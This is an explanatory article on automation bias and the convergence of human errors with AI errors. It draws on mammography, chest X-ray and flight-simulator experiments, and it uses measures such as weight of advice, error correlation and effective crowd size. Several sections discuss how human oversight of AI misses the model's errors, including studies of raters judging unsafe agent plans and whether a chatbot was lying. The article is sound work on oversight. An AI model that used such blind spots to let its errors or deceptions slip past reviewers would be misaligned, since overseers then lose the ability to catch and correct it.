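# Does Working Alongside AI Make Human Judgment Converge Toward the Model's Errors?

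## What does it mean for human judgment to converge on a model's errors?

Human judgment converges on a model's errors when people who use the model come to make the same mistakes it does, including ones they would have avoided alone. Many people now make professional judgments with an AI system's answer in front of them. Radiologists read scans on which software has outlined suspicious regions, forecasters compare their estimates with a model's, and programmers and writers edit drafts that a model produced. This help often raises average accuracy, but the systems are sometimes wrong, and their users sometimes repeat the errors.

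Suppose a radiologist finds a small cancer on a mammogram, then passes the same image as normal six weeks later when she reads it with AI software that marks nothing. Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham saw this pattern in an experiment published in July 2026. Ten readers looked at 14 cancers that a commercial AI tool had missed, and the median reader caught 71% of them without the tool and 39% with it, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The experiment was small, but the readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues from the same group.

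*AI-wrong cases* are those in which the AI's answer is incorrect. The *catch rate* is the share of these cases in which the person's final answer is right, here 39%. The *unaided baseline* is the share of the same cases that the same or comparable people get right without AI, here 71%.

### Four effects that are easy to confuse

The radiologist accepted a wrong answer while it was on her screen. That is by definition convergence on an error, but it may last only while the software is on, and she might find the tumour again if she read the scan alone the next day.

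Suppose instead that the tool regularly misses tumours near the chest wall, and that after a year of working with it she has stopped looking there. She then misses them even when the system is down. This is *carry-over*, a bias learned from an AI that persists in judgments made without it. It is also a form of convergence, and a harder one to undo because switching off the software doesn't remove it. A lasting change in how she reads scans counts as carry-over only if it reproduces the tool's error, since she could also have learned something true about tumours from the tool.

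*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill after a tool takes over its exercise, and it does not imply convergence. A radiologist who has lost practice may, when the system is down, miss specks of calcium that the software would have marked. These new errors fall on cases the model gets right, so they make her judgment less like the model's. Deskilling can still lead to convergence indirectly, because someone who can no longer read a scan unaided has little basis for rejecting the software's answer when it is wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) guessed at the same link among pilots, suggesting that those who switch the computer off to keep up their flying skills are probably also better at monitoring it.

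*Homogenisation* is a reduction in the differences between people's outputs, whether or not those outputs are wrong. Suppose five forecasters estimate a quantity whose true value is 60, and their estimates range from 20 to 80. After they all consult a model that gives 58, their estimates range from 55 to 60, so they are both more alike and more accurate. If the model had given 30, their estimates might have clustered just as tightly around 30. The spread would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing the estimates with the true value.

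### False alarms and missed events

People followed faulty machines long before current AI systems existed, and the clearest early experiments came from aviation. Psychologists in that field called the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself *automation bias*. It leads to *errors of commission*, in which a person acts on a false alarm or a wrong instruction, and *errors of omission*, in which a person, like the radiologist, misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

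Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999, and Skitka's *Automation*, her final report to NASA, gives the counts. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always accurate.

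The aid prompted correctly on 88 of 100 events. It failed to announce six, and on the other six it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. The average student's results were as follows.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a false directive | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

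Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its false directives, but this result is less firm than the one for omissions because it has no true control. The unaided students never received a directive to follow, so the "about 6" in the table is inferred from their total score.

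The aid improved performance overall, as the bottom row shows. The average student got about eleven more events right where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. But students became much worse at noticing events the aid missed, which total scores alone don't reveal. Each correct prompt added about an eighth of an event to a student's score, and each failure subtracted about half of one. If students had kept trusting the aid as before, it would have stopped improving total scores once it failed on roughly one event in five. They might have trusted it less, though, and those who thought the aid less reliable made fewer errors.

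The students followed the aid even though they didn't think it was infallible. On average they believed it caught about 81% of events, but it actually caught 94%. Professional pilots also acted in a way that didn't match their stated beliefs. Aviation Today reported that in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although they could have checked five other signs of fire in the cockpit. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

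Skitka also tested several remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, putting the word "Verify" on each directive, and telling students that they must check made no difference to either kind of error. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but did not change omission errors. A plausible reason is that a false directive gives a forewarned person something to check, while a missing alert does not.

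People can therefore converge on one kind of machine error and not the other. In the Nottingham experiment, readers repeated the tool's misses but were better at dismissing healthy cases when the tool had wrongly flagged them. *The message matters*, a paper on computer prompts, summarises other mammography studies which found that wrong prompts did increase readers' false alarms.

### Why people follow a faulty system

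One way human judgment can converge on a model's errors is through *anchoring*, which means adjusting too little from the first value or answer one has seen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Everyone could see that the number came from a wheel, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A model's estimate can also act as an anchor if a person sees it before forming a view.

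Anchoring explains errors in numerical estimates better than it explains a missed tumour, for which reduced attention is the more natural explanation. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people grow complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The simulated flights created these conditions. The joystick task never paused and needed more steady attention than anything else on the screen, so the gauges were easy to leave to the aid.

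People may also rely on an aid to save effort. Checking takes time and helps only when the system is wrong, which is rare with a good system. "Most people will take the road of least cognitive effort," Skitka and her co-authors wrote. Their data support this only in part. Students with the aid reported trying as hard as the others, and they were no better at tracking the target, so any effort they saved on the gauges did not improve their tracking. However, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though this is a correlation among 39 people and the causation could run in either direction.

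### How much weight advice deserves

Tversky and Kahneman's wheel carried no information about Africa, so any movement toward it was a mistake. Advice from a competent system is different, and this complicates the most common measure of its influence. Researchers who study advice-taking often ask people for an estimate, show them some advice and let them revise. The *weight of advice* is the shift toward the advice divided by the initial distance from it:

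weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a museum planner expects 300 visitors on Saturday. A model forecasts 500, and she revises her forecast to 400. She has moved half the gap between the two forecasts, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the model and 1 if she had adopted its forecast.

Her weight is 0.5 whatever the turnout, so it doesn't show whether she relied on the model too much. If 480 people turn up, her revision cut her error from 180 to 80, and she should have moved further toward the model's estimate. If 310 turn up, the same revision raised her error from 10 to 90.

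Giving the model a high weight can even be the correct policy. Suppose that neither her estimates nor the model's are biased, that their errors are independent, and that her errors are typically about 100 visitors and the model's about 50. The weighted average with the smallest expected squared error then gives the model a weight of 100² ÷ (100² + 50²), or 0.8, so she should have revised her estimate to 460. On the Saturday when 310 people come, that estimate is off by 150, while her own guess was off by 10.

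So a person can follow the best available rule and still be drawn toward the model's answer whenever it is wrong. The planner cannot tell on which Saturdays the model is wrong. If she could, she could rely on it heavily on most Saturdays and hardly at all on the others. The average weight she gives the model across all Saturdays would not show whether she had this ability.

### Accuracy where the AI is wrong

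The evidence has to come from cases where the AI is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) defines *over-reliance* as being less accurate on those cases with the AI's help than without it. The paper reports an experiment at Google DeepMind that allows this comparison. Paid raters judged whether sentences written by a language model were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. The analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

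Some raters saw only the web searches and quotations that the fact-checker had gathered. They were 79.3% accurate when its verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When its verdict was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. Other raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict. Their accuracy rose to about 86% when the verdict was right, but fell significantly below that of unaided raters when it was wrong. The gain and the loss roughly offset each other, so their overall accuracy was not detectably different from that of unaided raters.

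The raters who saw only evidence passed the test, but they still got more than a third of the AI-wrong cases wrong. *Oversight*, meaning people checking an AI's work with the ability and authority to correct or stop it, depends on how many of the AI's errors get past them, not on whether the AI has made them worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count error detection among the aims of oversight and note that it depends on whether the errors are detectable. The opposite failing is *under-reliance*, in which a person fails to use the AI's answer when it is right and their own is wrong. Someone who ignores the AI entirely will never over-rely on it, but will also get no benefit from it.

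Cases that a model gets wrong are often hard for people too, so a low detection rate among people using the model is weak evidence that it misled them unless they are compared with people working without it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* that 20 readers using prompting software found only 52% of the cancers in a set chosen to include many that the software had missed. The software might have misled them, or the cancers might have been nearly invisible. To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers had 19 other readers examine the same films without the software. Those readers found more of the cancers, especially the ones the software had missed, but readers had not been randomly assigned to the two conditions.

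Deskilling can also distort the baseline, which is how well people do without the tool. If years of assistance have eroded their unaided skill, they will do badly on cases the AI gets wrong, with or without the tool. The gap between the two conditions closes, and over-reliance seems to disappear only because the baseline has dropped. A baseline measured before the tool was introduced, or in comparable people who never used it, avoids this problem.

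On a yes-or-no question, anyone who is wrong when the AI is wrong has given the AI's answer. Forecasts, programs and essays, however, can go wrong in many ways. A forecaster who finds a model's wrong estimate absurd and overcorrects in the opposite direction does worse without moving closer to the model's error. For this kind of work, a drop in accuracy isn't enough to show convergence. People's mistakes also have to match the model's.

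## Why does it matter whether the human and the model make the same mistakes?

When a person and a model answer the same question and only one is wrong, their disagreement is a reason to look again. When both make the same mistake, they agree, so their answers give no reason to look again. The value of having a person check a model therefore depends on how often the two make the same mistake, as well as how often each is wrong.

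*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) defines the safety of a human-AI team by how likely both are to miss the same hazard. In its example, a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 6% of the hazards (0.2 × 0.3). If the assistant misses every hazard that the researcher misses, both miss 20%, which is no better than the researcher working alone.

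### The chance that both are wrong

Most real pairs fall between these extremes. If one judge is wrong with probability p and the other with probability q, then

P(both wrong) = pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The product pq is how often both would be wrong if their errors were unrelated. The symbol φ (phi) stands for their *error correlation*, which measures how far their errors overlap beyond chance. It is 0 when their errors coincide only by chance and 1 when they err on exactly the same cases. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the whole second term the excess joint error.

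If two judges have error rates of p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, they are wrong together on 2% of cases when the correlation between their errors, φ, is 0, and on 8% when φ is 0.5. Testing them separately would not reveal this fourfold difference, because each judge's accuracy is the same in both situations.

Two judges who are both wrong may still disagree if the question has many possible answers, so the formula gives an upper limit on the errors that go unnoticed because the judges agree.

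### A thousand cases

Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A person working alone gets 80% right, both among the cases the AI gets right and among those it gets wrong. With the AI's help, she gets 95% right among the cases the AI gets right and 40% among those it gets wrong.

| Cases | Right without help | Right with help |
|---|---|---|
| 900 where the AI is right | 720 | 855 |
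| 100 where the AI is wrong | 80 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 800 | 895 |

Her accuracy rises from 80% to 89.5%, but her catch rate falls from 80% to 40%. The cases that both she and the AI get wrong triple from 20 to 60, and the error correlation rises from 0 to 0.54. An employer who tracked only her accuracy would see a clear improvement, even though her review of the AI's work now does slightly more harm than good. She corrects 40 of the AI's errors but adds 45 of her own, and the AI alone would have scored 90%.

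The AI's help prevents 135 errors she would make alone and causes 40 new ones. That is a net benefit if all errors are about equally harmful, as they might be for a company sorting customer emails into folders. The help does more harm than good if an error on a case the AI gets wrong is more than 135 ÷ 40, or about 3.4, times as harmful as an error on a case it gets right. This could easily happen if the AI tends to miss rare cancers while most of the errors it prevents are needless follow-up scans.

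Shi and colleagues found a trade-off of this sort when they asked people whether plans for AI agents were safe. People without help recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans. The figure was 81.2% with one kind of AI help and 84.9% with another, although accuracy on safe plans rose. If approving a dangerous plan is much worse than blocking a harmless one, the gain on safe plans doesn't make up for the loss on unsafe ones.

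A person's independence from the AI is valuable only if someone can tell which of two conflicting answers is right. Suppose the employer sends every disagreement between the person and the AI to a third judge. If she works without help, the third judge receives 260 cases, and only the 20 joint errors go unreviewed. If she works with help, the third judge receives just 85 cases, but 60 joint errors go unreviewed. A third judge who was always right would bring the final accuracy to 98% in the first arrangement and 94% in the second. One who was right 80% of the time would bring it to 92.8% and 92.3%, a difference that hardly justifies 175 extra reviews.

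The wider results from Shi and colleagues resemble the invented example. They collected judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether a statement was true or a chatbot was lying. They took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. Without help, these human answers were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong. When raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, that fell to 20.6%. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right, and overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

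In a different arrangement, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and suggested answers to the parts it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but the share of Gemini's errors that raters caught fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers could not establish that raters had been randomly assigned, so some of these differences may reflect who took part. They also scored people against answers the models had given separately, which could differ from the advice shown on screen.

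A model's help does not always make people catch fewer of its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two leading answers gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On the 76 questions it got wrong, they scored 5.3 points higher than people without help, though this difference could be due to chance.

### How many opinions is a crowd worth?

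Organisations often guard against individual mistakes by asking several people. This works because one person's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate, but errors that everyone shares do not cancel. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation, ρ (rho), then N judges are worth

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, in the sense that their average is as precise as the average of that many independent judges. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred judges are worth 100 ÷ 20.8, or about five. Recruiting more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which here is exactly five. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, described limits of this kind as "remarkably low". If a shared tool raised ρ from 0.2 to 0.4, the same hundred people would be worth about two and a half.

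Agreement among AI judges can be misleading when they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On the 319 questions where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. People who consult the same model can still differ from it, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence as they follow it more closely.

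The social scientist Scott Page describes the role of differences within a group in his *diversity prediction theorem*:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

Crowd error is the squared error of the group's average estimate, and diversity is the average squared distance of the individual estimates from that average. Suppose the true value is 60 and three forecasters say 40, 55 and 70. Their average is 55, so the crowd error is 5², or 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 25 and 100, which average 175. The squared distances from 55 are 225, 0 and 225, so diversity is 150. Subtracting diversity from the average individual error gives 175 − 150 = 25, which is the crowd error.

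Now suppose the three consult a model that forecasts 50, and revise their forecasts to 47, 50 and 53. The average individual error falls from 175 to 106, but diversity falls from 150 to 6, so the crowd error rises from 25 to 100. All three forecasts are now too low, so one forecaster's overestimate no longer offsets another's underestimate.

Diversity is not good in itself. Forecasts of 25, 55 and 85 have four times the diversity of the original three, but the average individual error rises by as much as the diversity does, so the crowd error stays at 25. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the theorem guarantees only that a crowd's error never exceeds the average individual error.

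### Counting the model once per person

The museum planner from the previous section, whose errors were typically about 100 visitors, did best by giving a weight of 0.8 to a model whose errors were typically about 50. Suppose the museum averages the forecasts of a hundred such planners, who all use this weight and whose own errors are independent. Each planner's typical error falls from 100 to about 45. But the model's forecast makes up four fifths of every planner's forecast, so averaging does not remove the model's error. The group's forecast is typically off by about 40, whereas the average of the planners' unaided forecasts would typically be off by only 10.

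*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses this problem with a mathematical model of experts who each combine an AI forecast with their own knowledge. Each expert gives the AI weight because it is useful, so its forecast is overrepresented in the group's average even if nobody over-relies on it. For example, a weight of 0.8 is right for a planner working alone, but the best combination of a hundred independent planners and one AI gives the AI a weight of only about 0.04.

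Giving some planners more weight than others would not solve this. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that any weight on a person's forecast applies both to what only that person knows and to what everyone knows. The INSEAD procedure instead uses the experts' forecasts from before and after they see the AI's. It starts with the average of the later forecasts and moves it toward the average of the earlier ones, or away from it if the experts used the AI too little. For the hundred planners, the best correction moves it about 95% of the way back to the earlier average.

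In three laboratory experiments, this corrected forecast was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the unaided crowd and the aided crowd, and in many cases more accurate. But the method requires a record of what people thought before they saw the AI's forecast, so a museum that displayed the model's number from the start could not use it.

### When many firms share one good algorithm

In the museum, someone averages the forecasts and could correct the average. Competing firms decide separately, and no one can adjust the overall result. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, this is called *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that competing firms can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any of their own evaluators.

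In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would usually get the evaluator's first choice, who might be an excellent candidate the algorithm had underrated.

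The result depends on two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top person on either list must be better on average than the runner-up on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because stronger candidates are then left over. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm would benefit from adopting, whatever the other firm did, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators. Each firm gains from choosing more accurately but ignores the fact that it leaves weaker candidates for the other firm.

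The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one of the paper's examples, with two firms and three candidates, sharing cut the hires' total value by about 4%. In an example with three firms, each firm's expected value was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing their advice selfishly still achieve at least half of the best possible total value. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Monoculture is therefore a weak reason to reject a much better algorithm, though it does justify measuring how shared advice affects the whole market.

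### Human errors were never independent

The examples so far have mostly assumed that people's errors start out independent of one another and of the model's, which is unrealistic. People learn from the same textbooks, and some cases are hard for everyone. Even programs written by separate teams have failed on the same inputs. Models are trained on text that people wrote, so they may share human errors before anyone uses them.

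There is evidence that people make some of the same mistakes as models even without AI help. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of language models with those of people on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions resolved before ChatGPT was released, people's forecasts leaned too high or too low on much the same topics as the models' (a correlation of 0.87, though across only five topics). In the study by Shi and colleagues, the errors of unaided people and models had a correlation of 0.41, well above zero but lower than the 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. The models in Spiro's study were more alike still.

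Whether the model's help does harm can depend on how correlated the planners' errors were before they used it. In the museum example, the help makes the average forecast worse only if the planners' own average is more accurate than that of six independent planners. Spiro cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.1, a hundred planners are as accurate as about nine independent ones, and the model's help increases the typical error of their average from 33 to about 41. At 0.2, they are less accurate than five independent planners, and the same help reduces the error from 46 to 41. The group still gives the model too much weight in that case, since the best weighting of the planners' and model's forecasts would reduce the error to about 34.

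When a person and an AI already share information, the person can also mistake the AI's agreement for new evidence. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease because of a blood test, and an AI that has read the same test agrees. If she treats its agreement as separate evidence, she counts the test twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who make this mistake. In the model, the AI's advice still helps when the two have little information in common. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse, while advice from a strong one can still improve them. With a large overlap, it is always best for either the person or the AI to decide alone.

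So a correlation between people's errors and a model's does not by itself show that the model influenced them. The better measure is how much the correlation changes with assistance, on the same cases and against the same model. Even a rise does not necessarily mean that people adopted the model's errors. If the person in the thousand-case example had help, got every case right that the AI got right, and still caught 80% of the AI's errors, her error correlation with the AI would rise from 0 to 0.43. She would have adopted no extra errors, and the correlation would rise only because her remaining mistakes would be the 20 she shared with the AI from the start.

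The number of questions that the human and the model both get wrong also has to rise, as it did in the Sonnet comparison. The figures from Shi and colleagues imply that the committees and Sonnet were both wrong on about 22% of questions when the committees had no help and about 28% when Sonnet helped them, while the correlation between their errors rose from roughly 0.4 to 0.6. With Sonnet's help, the committees' errors resembled Sonnet's about as closely as Gemini's errors did.

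## Do radiologists miss what the AI misses?

In reading experiments, radiologists are more likely to miss a cancer when the AI has missed it. Yet in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found more cancers than screening without it. Both can be true because AI tools mark most cancers, so finding more of those can outweigh missing more of the few left unmarked. How many more radiologists miss is much less certain than the best-known experiments suggest.

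### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do about a breast finding. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists thought an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

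| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

People usually cite these figures as a drop in accuracy. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reported that experienced radiologists "saw their accuracy fall from 82% to 45.5%". But the two percentages come from different mammograms, and no radiologist read any of them without a suggestion on screen. The effect of the wrong suggestions therefore depends on how well the radiologists would have done alone, which the experiment didn't measure. If the very experienced readers would have got half of those 12 cases right, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 5 points, but if they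 would have got 80% right, the drop was about 35 points.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) credits the experiment with strong internal validity, partly because the same readers saw both right and wrong suggestions. That design rules out differences between readers as an explanation for the results, but not differences between cases, which are the more serious problem here.

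Still, harder cases are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A real AI tends to fail on difficult images, but here the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so there was no built-in reason for those 12 mammograms to be harder than the rest. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced readers followed it more than the others did, scoring 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 1.2 for very experienced readers. The three groups' accuracy was within three percentage points when the suggestion was right but differed by up to 26 points when it was wrong. This pattern is what one would expect if the less experienced readers were relying on the suggestions for much of their accuracy.

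In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session and saw simulated AI results in the other three. Those results were wrong for four patients with lung cancer and eight without. The researchers later excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story.

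Without AI, the remaining five radiologists missed an estimated 2.7% of the four cancers. When the AI called the same cancers normal, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's result. False alarms also rose. For the eight healthy patients, the radiologists asked for needless scans in 51.4% of readings without AI and in 80.5% to 86.0% when the AI called the X-rays abnormal. Each figure for missed cancers is based on only 20 readings per session, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the same radiologists had found nearly all of these cancers without AI, so their misses show over-reliance on the AI and not just the difficulty of the cases.

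A more recent experiment in Milan, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, used each radiologist's own first answer as the baseline. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step. In 180 readings, the radiologist recorded an answer before seeing an altered suggestion, and in 61 of those, about a third, the radiologist moved from a correct answer toward the AI's wrong one. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary screening, because half of the women in the set had cancer and it is easier to give way on a one-step change of category than on whether there is a tumour.

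### Missed cancers and false alarms

The Nottingham experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which readers' catch rate fell from 71% to 39%, used real errors made by Lunit, a commercial product. The 10 readers viewed 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's mistakes. It had failed to mark 14 of the 40 cancers and had wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy women.

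For the 14 healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked, readers' median specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. So readers agreed more often with the AI's errors when it marked nothing, but less often with its false alarms.

A likely reason, also suggested for the flight simulator, is that a false alarm gives people something to check, while a missing alert does not. An experienced reader can examine a marked spot and decide it is harmless. In the editorial that accompanied the paper, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser noted that experienced readers judged the false marks well but were prone to automation bias when the software missed a cancer, as Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

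But the readers may have been following the AI even when they seemed to resist it. The software outlined any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100, so a "false alarm" could have a very low score. AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, and only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, readers were following the software's opinion in both halves of the experiment, and the apparent asymmetry comes partly from the researchers' threshold for marking a region.

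Other experiments support the idea that the display matters. The radiologists who read chest X-rays saw only "Abnormal" or "Normal", with no score, and false alarms strongly influenced them. Experience matters too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI gave false findings, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called a scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. The Nottingham result therefore doesn't show that radiologists can generally be left to deal with false alarms.

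All ten readers worked without AI first, so the order of the rounds may also have affected the results. Practice and memory would normally make a second reading better, so they can't account for the missed cancers. But the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, perhaps because they sensed that they had recalled too many women in the first. They would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, as the study found, without reacting to any individual AI error. A control group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have shown whether this happened.

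The eye-tracking offers some evidence against this. According to Hall, the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, but a general loss of interest should have changed it on the other cases too. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the false alarms, fixations were slightly shorter with AI. The researchers concluded that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and missed lesions as a result.

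The change in search seems too small to explain the missed cancers. Readers made about one fewer fixation over a 30-second reading, yet they missed nearly half of the cancers they had previously found. Some may well have looked straight at a tumour and judged it harmless because the software hadn't marked it. In that case, the AI affected their decisions more than their search, and telling radiologists to look harder would not fix the problem.

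The size of the fall is uncertain because the study tested one product on ten readers who had little experience of reading with AI. The direction is less uncertain because it agrees with the chest X-ray experiment and with the older study of prompting software by Alberdi and colleagues. Bernstein and colleagues report that when that software had missed a cancer, 46% of readings without it were correct, compared with 21% of readings with it.

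The Nottingham researchers advised manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks, but to do so without adding more marks. These aims conflict because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the threshold for a mark, which adds marks. Readers took a median of 34 seconds over images with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over images with none.

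### A narrower search can still be a better one

Looking at less of an image isn't necessarily bad. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered less of the breast area, 9.5% instead of 11.1%, but they spent longer on regions with a lesion, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4.

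With AI support, the radiologists' accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This measure is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, though that difference could be due to chance. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggested that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and let them move quickly through normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look.

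The same habit would produce the Nottingham result whenever a low score is wrong. An average over 75 cancers could hide this, just as the rise in overall accuracy did in the earlier thousand-case example. Gommers acknowledged that over-reliance on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers, but considered the risk relatively low because AI now reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do. That is a good reason to expect the AI to be wrong rarely, but it is irrelevant to how often radiologists will notice its errors.

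### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Radiologists can also use AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The experiment varied whether they saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray. Its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did.

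The radiologists' estimates moved toward the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. Assistance helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. If radiologists had combined the AI's predictions correctly with their own judgment, the extra information would never have made them do worse on average, so they must have been combining the two badly.

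Agarwal and colleagues describe how with a formula about odds. Odds of 1 to 2 mean one chance of disease for every two chances of no disease, or a probability of 33%. In simplified form,

log odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from one's own information)

A radiologist who reasons perfectly has b and d equal to 1, and takes from the AI only evidence she doesn't already have. The researchers found that radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own, so b was smaller than d, which the paper calls *automation neglect*. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen in the same X-ray, so they counted shared evidence twice, like the doctor with the blood test. The paper calls this *signal dependence neglect*.

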